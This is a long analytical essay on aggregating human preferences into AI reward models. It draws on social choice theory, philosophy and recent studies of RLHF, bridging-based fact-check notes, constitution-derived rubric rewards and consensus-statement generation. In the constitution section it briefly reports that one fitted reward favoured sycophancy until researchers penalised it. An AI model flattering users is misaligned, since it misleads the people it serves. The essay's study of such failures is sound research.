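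Mongin also doubts that a taste gains moral force when other people share it. Preferring reading to gymnastics doesn't give someone a good reason to skip exercise, or a claim to more public money for libraries, and he sees no reason why this should change if everyone shared the preference. One could answer that when a taste is unanimous, nobody can complain about paying for other people's tastes. That would make a shared taste fairer to reward than a personal one, but the developer would still need a reason to think that satisfying it does any good.

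People can share prejudices as well. Imagine that every rater in a town prefers answers that describe a local travelling community as thieves. If the raters include no travellers, the agreement comes from leaving them out, and a more representative pool would reveal disagreement. But a wider pool won't help if some travellers believe the same thing about their community. Bridging won't help either if people in every camp hold the prejudice.

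### Agreement based on contradictory beliefs

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If a man thinks his chance of winning is p, the duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) to him, so he will want to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer the duel to no duel.

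Their two chances of winning can't add up to 170%, so at least one man is wrong. If they agreed on the odds, the values they placed on the duel would add up to −4 whatever the odds, because one man would gain 1 and the other would lose 5. At even odds, each would expect to lose 2. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that society should forbid it.

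The same problem could easily arise with a chatbot. Suppose two neighbours in a boundary dispute each ask whether to settle or go to court, and each expects to win. Both may prefer an answer that recommends going to court. A reward model would learn to score this advice highly because people on opposite sides like it, although going to court will cost at least one neighbour a lot of money.

Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour, which an international organisation will pay for. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening their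 traditions.

He argues that whoever decides on the inhabitants' behalf needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The decision-maker must therefore look at why the inhabitants want the bridge, and their reasons conflict. So the unanimous vote doesn't settle whether to build it, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

Mongin's definition seems too broad for some political agreements. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because no religion is true. Their unanimity is spurious under Mongin's definition because their reasons differ. But they don't disagree about what religious freedom will bring, and both can get what they expect, whereas at least one group in the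 bridge example will be disappointed.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use a narrower test that fits this difference. They reason that tastes can't be wrong but beliefs can. An option passes only if everybody prefers it and some single belief, if they all held it, would give each of them a reason to prefer it. The duel fails because no single belief gives both men more than a 5/6 chance of winning. The bridge might pass. If those who want rapid change would also welcome a little convenience, a shared belief that the bridge will change nothing else would give everyone a reason to build it. But that belief only has to be possible, so a bridge that passes the test may still destroy a way of life that half the country loves.

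The 2004 paper has a stricter condition, which requires society to be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the odds of each outcome. Together with standard assumptions about rational choice, this implies that society's utilities and beliefs are both weighted combinations of those of its members.

Mongin uses an urn example to show that even agreement on the odds can be misleading. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, then estimate the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. For someone who drew white, the total is even only if the other person also drew white, so they put the chance at 10%. If both say 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white. The total is therefore two and the right answer is 100%, but every weighted average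 of their estimates is 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same kind of objection to the 2004 condition, noting that it can contradict what everybody would prefer if they pooled their private information.

One could instead require people to agree about the outcomes they want and let their beliefs differ. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on a principle of this kind, which respects unanimity if people's tastes over the relevant outcomes don't conflict. That principle would cover two parents who both want their child to recover and agree on a treatment for different medical reasons, but not the two duellists. To apply either test, a developer would need to ask raters separately what they want to happen and what they expect to happen, because a choice between two chatbot answers doesn't record either.

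### Leaving some preferences out

The theorem of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler extends work by the economist John Harsanyi. In deciding which preferences belong in the total, Harsanyi distinguished people's personal preferences from their ethical preferences, which are what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's circumstances and tastes.

Suppose 98 of 100 users can see and 2 are blind. Descriptions of images are worth 50 to each blind user and −0.5 to each sighted user, who has more to read. The sighted users personally prefer to leave the descriptions out. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 would expect to gain 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 from including them, so the users' ethical preferences agree even though their personal preferences conflict.

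If the extra reading made each sighted user worse off by 1.5, the same calculation would give −0.47. Everyone's ethical preference, as Harsanyi defined it, would then be to leave the descriptions out, and two people would lose something important so that 98 others could read a little less. Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning because it lets many small gains outweigh a serious loss. The result also depends on how strong each person's preferences are compared with other people's, which can't be determined from the raters' choices.

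Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require helping him hurt anyone. The exclusion works well if most users of a school chatbot would enjoy jokes humiliating one pupil. It is much harder to apply when someone learns that a colleague earns twice as much for the same work and wants the colleague's bonus cut. The motive could be envy or a sense of justice, and the person's choices would be the same either way.

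The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, which are preferences about how other people fare or live. He thought counting them gave some people's interests extra weight and others' too little. Suppose 10 of 100 users want a chatbot to write prayers, and this is worth 3 to each of them. It makes no difference to the other 90 users' own lives, but 60 of them disapprove, which counts as −1 each. If we count everything, the total is 30 − 60 = −30, and the 10 users lose something they value because others dislike how they live. Without the external preferences, the total is +30.

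But kindness towards strangers is an external preference too. If 90 users want a chatbot to refuse to help anyone poison the town's water, some may want this for their own safety and others for their neighbours' sake. Dworkin's rule would count only the users' concern for their own safety. The problem is worse for animals and future generations, who can't rate chatbots. Other people's concern for them may be the only sign in the data that their interests matter. Dworkin could protect potential victims with rights that no total of preferences can override, but then the reward alone would not be enough to protect them.

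The political theorist Robert Goodin defended "laundering" preferences, or leaving some out before adding up the rest. The alternative is to count every preference and then forbid the worst results. For example, a company could ban its chatbot from praising a terrible business plan. But the reward would still count users' liking for praise, so it would push the chatbot towards the most flattering answer the ban allowed. Leaving that preference out of the reward would remove this pressure.

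One reason for laundering preferences, or leaving some of them out of the reward, is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A user may enjoy flattery and still wish the chatbot wouldn't offer it, just as a smoker may wish not to want cigarettes. Leaving that enjoyment out of the reward then respects the user's considered view. But people can also disown a preference out of shame. A gay man in a hostile community may wish he weren't gay, and a chatbot that followed this wish would side with the people who made him ashamed.

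The table applies four of these tests to preferences that everybody in a group might share. The last column contains a preference most people would want to keep.

| Test | Liking for flattery | Wish to fight the duel | Hostility to a minority | Concern for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some shared belief must support it | Keeps | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Harsanyi: no antisocial preferences | Keeps | Keeps | Removes | Keeps |
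| Dworkin: no external preferences | Keeps | Keeps | Removes | Removes |
| Goodin: no preferences people disown | Removes, if they disown it | Keeps | Removes, if they disown it | Keeps |

A developer could combine the tests, but each one requires information about beliefs, motives or second thoughts that a simple comparison doesn't provide.

### Needs and political principles

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that the strength of a preference is a poor measure of how strong a claim it gives someone. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man has a weaker claim on other people's help with the monument than on their help with getting enough to eat, even though he wants the monument more. Most of us judge such claims by an objective standard, one that doesn't depend only on the person's own preferences.

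An objective standard suits cases where helping one person means not helping another. Suppose a hospital's chatbot can pass only one message to a nurse. A patient with chest pain should come before one who badly wants a different television channel, even if the second patient complains much more. The standard also tends to favour what people share, since nearly everybody needs food and relief from pain.

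The man with the monument is also the hardest case, because he could ask why other people's view of his needs should count for more than his own. Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective criteria seem inconclusive and possibly circular. But his example is about scarce help. A chatbot can help the man design his monument without taking food from anybody, so a low urgency score is a reason to put the monument behind more urgent requests, not to refuse it.

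Rawls listed primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. He thought people would want these whatever else they wanted. A musician and a farmer have different aims, but each needs freedom and some money to pursue them. Chatbots may offer similar all-purpose goods. Participants in PRISM largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and these qualities are useful for very different purposes.

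Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A wheelchair user may need more money than someone else to get to work, and a dense page of accurate text is less useful to someone with dyslexia. Primary goods also leave many choices open. A list of all-purpose goods can't determine, for example, which of two equally fluent poems a reader should get.

In a 2020 paper on AI and values, Iason Gabriel applied Rawls's political ideas to AI alignment. He argued that, because people disagree deeply about morality, the task is to find fair principles they could endorse despite their disagreements, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He suggested three ways to do this. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus on human rights, the second is to choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own place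 in society, and the third is to combine people's views through social choice methods such as voting.

Human rights seem a promising basis for a shared reward because people with very different beliefs already support them, but those people often disagree about how a right applies to a particular request. They may support the right in general terms because they expect to argue about its limits later, whereas a chatbot has to apply it when the request comes. In the comments on Miller's essay, one reader suggested that AI systems should obey the relevant human authority within the limits of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other human rights law. Another replied that this law is so weakly enforced that a system that rigidly followed it would transform society, perhaps in ways that people would regard as a failure of alignment.

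### Corrected wishes and human nature

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes working out what people would want if they understood their situation better. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, so you bring that. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by asking what they would want if they knew what you know.

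Yudkowsky extrapolates a person's wishes by asking what they would want if they had more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better self-understanding, including some extra self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Someone who campaigns against green shoes might stop after discovering that they were motivated by bitterness towards the people who wear them. In coherent extrapolated volition, which extends this approach to humanity as a whole, an AI system acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere and holds back where they conflict.

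Extrapolation works well for the duel, because at least one man would back out if both had the same evidence and agreed on the odds. It could also weaken people's taste for flattery, once they saw how much flattery had harmed them.

Better information doesn't always bring agreement. Francis I and Charles V would both still have wanted to rule Milan even if they had known every fact about it and each other. Someone must also decide which arguments may change a person's mind. Arbital excludes those that "hack" the brain, and notes that imagining a person with more self-control raises the question of which part of that person should control the rest. These are questions about values, and someone must answer some of them before the method can be used.

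Extrapolation also fits badly with premise 2, which appeals to what a person already values. The friend who gets lemonade can say whether the lemonade was a good guess. But if a developer tells a believer that she would give up her faith after a thousand years of reflection, she has no way to check this and little reason to accept it as a justification.

Another approach is to look for shared values in evolved human nature. People share many moral intuitions because they inherited similar brains. On this view, "human values" means the preferences that evolution gave nearly everyone, such as a sense of fairness, a fondness for parks and flowers, and a strong wish that humanity should survive. These preferences rank only some outcomes. They imply that human extinction would be terrible, for example, but don't settle how to balance personal freedom against social cohesion.

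The case for counting shared preferences is most convincing for survival, where almost everybody agrees and evolution explains why. But evolution can also explain some shared mistakes. People like sugar because it was scarce for most of human history, and many now eat too much of it.

But evolution also gave people a desire for dominance and a tendency to favour their own group, and these would count too if being evolved were enough to make a preference count. Genes that humans share also produce different blood types, so a common ancestry doesn't guarantee a common morality. And anyone who wants to correct the taste for sugar needs some standard besides evolution. If that standard is what people would want on reflection, the appeal to human nature depends on extrapolation and has the same difficulties.

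Miller doubts that AI could align with "humans in general". Evolutionary biology describes individuals whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict, even within a family. He imagines a household robot serving two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, and asks whose preferences it should follow. He accepts that people in most cultures rank some acts in the same order, with murder worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade. That ranking is a shared component of human preferences, but the robot couldn't use it to settle everyday family disagreements, such as whether the teenager may go out tonight.

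### What raters are doing when they rate

Which shared preferences count also depends on why developers consult raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgements to new cases, providing evidence, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. The evidence can be about facts or about what a community believes and prefers, so a rater who reports a taste is providing evidence about the community's preferences.

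If the raters' job is to apply the developers' judgements to more cases, the preferences they share with one another matter only if the developers share them too. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, an early RLHF system. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. Raters selected this way will agree with one another a good deal, partly because they were chosen for agreeing with the developers.

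When raters judge facts, their agreement matters because it makes an answer more likely to be right, so a shared preference counts only to the extent that raters reached it independently and by reasonably reliable means. Suppose each of 101 raters has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a medical answer is accurate, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. If all the raters rely on the same misleading website, their majority judgment is little better than one rater's.

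When developers collect evidence about a community's tastes, disagreement is part of what they want to measure. Coyne argues that they should then record the percentage of people who hold each view, rather than a yes or no, and should not treat low agreement as a sign of bad data. Developers who have accurately measured a shared preference still have to decide whether a system should satisfy it.

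Raters with authority, whom Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", can settle a question even if they disagree. He thinks a single rater lacks this authority, but a random or representative group could have it if the developers agree to be bound by its decisions. Majority rule is then one reasonable way to decide, and nobody needs to show that the minority secretly shares the majority's view. A group that decides what counts as harmful must still stay within a reasonable understanding of harm, so it couldn't define a minority's existence as harmful just because most members disliked that minority.

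This differs from the original argument because people's reason to accept the result now comes partly from a fair procedure instead of from shared values. A person who loses a vote can accept the result without valuing it, especially if she may win on another issue. But the procedure isn't fair if developers select raters for agreeing with the company or remove those who disagree with the majority, and those developers can't then claim that the public decided.

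The wording of the question affects which role raters take. "Which answer do you prefer?" prompts raters to report their taste, and many may choose the flattering answer. "Is this assessment of the business plan accurate?" calls for evidence, and "Should the system be able to give this answer?" calls for a decision that also concerns other people. The same person could answer the three questions differently without being inconsistent. Coyne suggests that vague instructions, such as to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", leave raters unsure which role to take. He thinks this may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

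Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. The company could decide on style, people with relevant knowledge could judge medical accuracy, a survey could establish what the community finds offensive, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should discuss a contested election. This seems better than asking one group of raters for an overall preference and hoping it reflects all four. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality matters when they conflict, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of who has the right to decide.

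Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and replace preferences with negotiated standards that differ according to each system's role. They also criticise developers for confusing a judgement about one norm with an overall preference. A rater who picks the less harmful of two answers may still prefer the other one overall.

This approach works well for discouraging flattery. Many patients enjoy reassurance, but most would agree that a good doctor tells them the truth. A medical chatbot could follow that shared standard even when its users would prefer reassurance in the moment. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may act as a tutor, an editor and something like a friend to the same person. A friend may praise a first novel more warmly than an editor should. Existing roles can also contain old prejudices, such as the expectation that a secretary should be a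 deferential woman. Negotiation could remove these prejudices, but only if the people they harm have enough power to insist on the change.

Believers and atheists might well agree that a good assistant comforts people in terms that mean something to them. Developers could test this by telling raters about the faith of the user who wrote "I'm struggling with a loss" and asking whether each reply meets that standard. If developers ask only which reply the rater would like to receive, an atheist will probably choose the secular one. The data will then show a disagreement about religion, even if the raters agree about how to treat someone who is grieving.

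## Turning shared components into one reward

To train a system, a developer has to turn many people's preferences into one number for each answer, usually by pooling their choices. But a choice doesn't record how much the person cares. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If each rater picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward puts it ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Yet on average, raters value B at 2.0 and A at 0.6.

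Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a similar case. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly, but poorer students lose advice they rely on to work out how to pay for college.

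### What a pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

When the fitting minimizes the loss, each answer's average win rate predicted from the rewards matches its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted win rate, so answers that win more often get higher rewards.

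With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose C is a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes less than B. If the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A, then B wins even though the majority prefers A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
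| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. B also has the higher average value, but the reward matches this only by luck. If the developer had added a clumsy paraphrase of A instead, A would have scored 80% and B 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes more generally that Borda can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

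Paraphrases are a real concern because language models produce many versions of the same answer, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), other researchers have shown that reweighting the loss can protect the reward from these duplicates.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

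### What it takes to learn the average

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a system serving everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices. The researchers show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks answers the same way after such a change. This rules out scoring an answer by the lowest reward anyone gives it. Among weighted sums, the average is the natural choice because it counts people equally.

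However, they also prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices. Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and A wins 55% of its comparisons with B. Two populations could produce this figure:

- Everyone picks A 55% of the time. A is ahead by 0.20 for each person, so it's also ahead by 0.20 on average.
- Of all raters, 60% pick A 90% of the time and 40% pick it 2.5% of the time. A is ahead by 2.20 for the first group and behind by 3.66 for the second, so on average it's behind by 0.15.

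More anonymous data would only confirm the 55%, but a second judgement from each rater would help distinguish the two populations. If raters judged the same pair twice, they would repeat their choice about half the time in the first population and 87% of the time in the second. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements from the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then approximately correct the training objective for that variation. To recover the average exactly, they ask every type of user to judge every pair.

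Even then, the average assumes that a more consistent rater cares more. That assumption also explains why the opening example can come out either way. If its raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking their favourite, A would win only 44% of the comparisons, because the 60% who prefer A care so little that they often pick B. But consistency barely distinguishes strong preferences from even stronger ones. Someone who values B at 5 more than A picks it 99.3% of the time, and someone who values it at 50 more can hardly pick it more often.

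A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium ones have the highest Borda count because they win 50.3% of their comparisons. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of two other answers.

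The same problem appeared in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Using rewards estimated for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, the Borda count favoured an option that was only the second or third choice of each group, while averaging the rewards favoured "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

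### Losing a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against two requirements. The first, Pareto optimality, is that the reward must keep any preference that everybody shares, so if every rater ranks one answer above another, the reward must too. The second, pairwise majority consistency, is that the reward model must produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

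Borda satisfies Pareto optimality, but the proof that pooling gives Borda assumes that the reward model can assign any scores. Ge and colleagues instead study linear rewards, which multiply fixed features of an answer by learned weights. They prove that fitting one with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both requirements.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the counterexample. Everyone prefers one answer to another, but the two have almost identical features. Ranking this pair correctly barely reduces the loss, because the difference in reward is tiny either way. Pairs whose features differ more have a much larger effect on the weights and can push them in a direction that ranks the unanimous pair incorrectly. Reward Basis Decomposition also fits linear rewards to fixed features, so its shared direction could plausibly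 make the same mistake, although the theorem doesn't cover its penalties.

Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on majorities violates Pareto optimality, because it can't distinguish a unanimous preference from a 51% majority. Their own rule meets both requirements. It starts from Copeland's method, which favours answers that beat many others by majority, and adds unanimous preferences as constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for the same purpose and reports fewer violations than the linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real preferences.

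These rules protect unanimous preferences but still have to rank everything else. A developer who wants to reward only the preferences people share needs a way to select them and a rule for combining them. Researchers have developed parts of several such methods, each of which selects shared preferences at a different stage, such as when choosing training comparisons, scoring answers, choosing principles, or writing statements.

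### Training only on agreement

The simplest method is to have several raters judge each pair, keep the pairs on which they agree, and fit an ordinary reward model to those. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a surprising reason why this could work. If one rater of each type judges a pair, then

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(sum of their reward differences)

The sum of the differences is the average difference multiplied by the number of raters, so unanimous choices contain the information needed to recover the average. Shirali and colleagues propose a training loss that uses only the data on which all types agree. They also prove that no loss of the kind they study can use data on which types disagree and still recover the right answer.

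The filter may leave very little data. Among five raters from the opening example, three value A at 1 more than B and two value B at 5 more than A. If they choose according to the formula, all five pick the same answer only 1.9% of the time, and when they do it's almost always B. The filter finds the answer with the higher average value but discards 98% of the judgements. If the raters always picked their favourite, they would never all agree and the filter would leave nothing.

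Suppose instead that the panel is drawn at random from a population where 80% always prefer one answer and 20% always prefer the other. Three raters agree 52% of the time, and in 98.5% of those cases they agree on the majority's answer. After filtering, the 80 to 20 split looks like 98.5 to 1.5, and the reward gap triples from 1.39 to 4.16. The filter is meant to remove divisive pairs, but it keeps about half of these and removes most of the evidence that they were divisive. Using more raters would remove more of these pairs but cost more.

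In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of filter to a benchmark for reward models, though not to their training data. The benchmark covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for judging the answers, then independently marked which of two answers better met each criterion, or called it a tie. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

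The students were applying a stated criterion, so their disagreements probably reflect error or a vague criterion more often than a difference in values. Someone who prefers short answers can still agree that another answer is more detailed. Filtering out disagreements is therefore safer here than it would be for a general question about which answer is better, but it also means the benchmark can't penalise a reward model for being confidently one-sided on those cases.

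Jin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 317,000 pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. For 69,000 of the pairs, GPT-4o wrote a preference that would favour one of the answers, and three other models checked that the label matched that preference. The reward model chose correctly on 73.7% of the benchmark's pairs excluding ties and 65.4% including them. These figures don't show whether filtering improves a reward, because the researchers don't compare filtered with unfiltered training data.

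Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a system from facing divisive questions. If raters never agreed about answers on abortion, the reward model will have no examples on the topic, but it will still score those answers. It will extrapolate the scores from other topics, and nobody will have checked whether they favour one side.

### Rewarding the bridging score

A developer could use disagreement to score each answer instead of discarding it. Li and colleagues propose a method of doing this for AI-written fact-checking notes, called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model predicts how different types of Community Notes rater would rate a draft. The system then calculates the draft's expected intercept from those predicted ratings and uses it as the reward for training the note writer.

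If the intercept weights two opposed camps equally, training will favour a draft with predicted ratings of 0.6 from both camps over one with 0.9 from one camp and 0.2 from the other, even if the camp with the 0.9 rating is much larger.

Predicting separate ratings, rather than the intercept directly, lets the developer see which group is predicted to object. But the reward is only as accurate as those predictions. If few notes in the training data divide people by age, for instance, the model may predict agreement where there is none.

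The 2025 paper proposes the method but reports no experiment with it. Li and colleagues warn that a simple version would push the writer towards safe, bland notes, and they suggest an extra reward for new styles or lines of research.

### AI-written notes on X

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test of AI-written notes with real raters. The researchers prompted existing models to write the notes instead of training one on ratings, and X's bridging algorithm decided which notes to display. The study therefore tests bridging as a way to select notes, not as a training signal.

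After users flagged a post as possibly misleading, a Grok model searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It declined to write one for 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because evidence was lacking. For the rest, it wrote notes that had to pass checks on links, length and tone. The researchers had refined the prompts by hand, and one included a request for sources from across the political spectrum.

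From November 2025 to January 2026, the system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reached Helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached Not Helpful status | 1.1% | 4.1% |

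X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, but the comparison is biased against the AI notes. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. With fewer ratings, the penalty on intercepts lowers a note's score more. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. On this measure, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Helpful status went to 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes, a difference small enough to be chance.

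The individual ratings suggest that the advantage was uneven. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among both politically neutral and left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters, the researchers' estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01. Their main model also implies that raters with a viewpoint factor above roughly 0.55, on the right, rated AI notes lower than human ones. The paper describes the notes as broadly accepted across the spectrum. That seems fair for average ratings, but most of the improvement came from the centre and left.

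The gain was also modest when the same person rated AI and human notes on the same post. Raters gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But they also more often said an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. An AI writer trained on the bridging score might learn to leave jokes alone, since unnecessary notes would get low ratings. It might also learn to avoid any post where people disagree about whether a correction is needed.

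### Agreeing on principles

People who disagree about particular answers may still accept the same principles. A developer could ask the public to vote on principles, keep those that do well in every group, and reward answers for following them. This requires a way to turn a written principle into a reward.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward of this kind from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The experiment tests what a developer can do once it has a list of principles, not whether the public agrees with those the company wrote.

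The researchers used a language model to break the constitution into 329 behaviours, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments to be useful. A language model scored each answer on each of the 89, and the reward was a weighted sum of those scores. The researchers asked the model they were about to train to rank answers in line with the constitution, and fitted the starting weights to its rankings. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set, and trained the model to imitate those answers.

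They tried this with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. To test political control, they used 2,000 questions on 25 topics in American politics. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models to the right, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful.

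The separate weights also showed that, for one model, the fitted reward favoured sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. A single score would have hidden this. The researchers corrected it by penalising sycophancy, then asked the models to rate the same text for users who said they liked it and for users who said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models. This is a practical way to remove a widely shared preference that a developer has reason not to reward, such as a taste for flattery.

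In another test, they altered some preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the systems they trained, but the rubric-based ones mostly didn't. The rubric could measure whether an answer treated men and women differently but not which sex the answer favoured, so it couldn't directly reward the stereotype.

Even if the public agreed on the list, the weights would still be undecided. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could only raise the reward and undesirable ones could only lower it. People might well agree on those directions, but directions alone settle a comparison only when one answer is at least as good as the other on every item. If two answers differ on ten items, and each item independently has an equal chance of favouring either answer, one answer is better on all ten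 only 0.2% of the time. In nearly every other case, the result depends on the weights.

The researchers let the two items on political argument either raise or lower the reward, because nobody can say in advance which a conservative argument should do. A public vote would probably run into the same problem. It could produce a principle such as "present both sides fairly", but people would still have to decide what fairness requires in a given answer.

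### Writing a statement for a group

Sometimes a group needs one text that all its members can accept, such as a statement on a policy. The Habermas Machine, an AI system for this purpose, generates complete statements, then uses votes and rounds of critique to find one with broad support. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the language model's output then limits which statements people can consider. They instead apply a fairness rule while the system is writing.

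Each participant first describes their opinion. The system gives that description to a language model and measures how likely the model is to write each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A continuation that fits the participant's opinion should be more likely. The system then judges each statement by how well it fits the participant it suits least, and looks for the statement that does best on this measure.

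Choosing one word at a time can produce vague statements, because a noncommittal word often offends nobody. For example, "We should restrict" may put off a participant who would be satisfied by a qualification later in the sentence. The researchers therefore tried looking four words ahead. They also tried beam search, which keeps several promising unfinished statements and extends them all.

They compared the methods on three issues, using opinions collected for the Habermas Machine. They scored each method by the highest perplexity among the participants' models, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave each word a probability of about one in four, on a geometric average.

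| Method | Worst participant's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four words ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, using prompts | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine, original statements | 15.69 |

These figures show that the search improves the score it is designed to improve, but not that people would prefer the results, because no participants judged them. The original Habermas Machine is at a further disadvantage because a different language model wrote its statements, as Blair and Larson acknowledge. Perplexity also rewards familiar phrasing, so a platitude may score well with everybody without expressing anything they believe.

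They did check the basic idea against human ratings from an earlier dataset, in which 42 people had written their views on abortion and rated five statements. The model's scores for the statements matched people's ratings better when it received more of what they had written, but even with the full text the correlation was fairly low. The rule of helping the worst-off person also assumes that a low score means the same thing for everyone, but someone who writes in an unusual style may get low scores for every statement.

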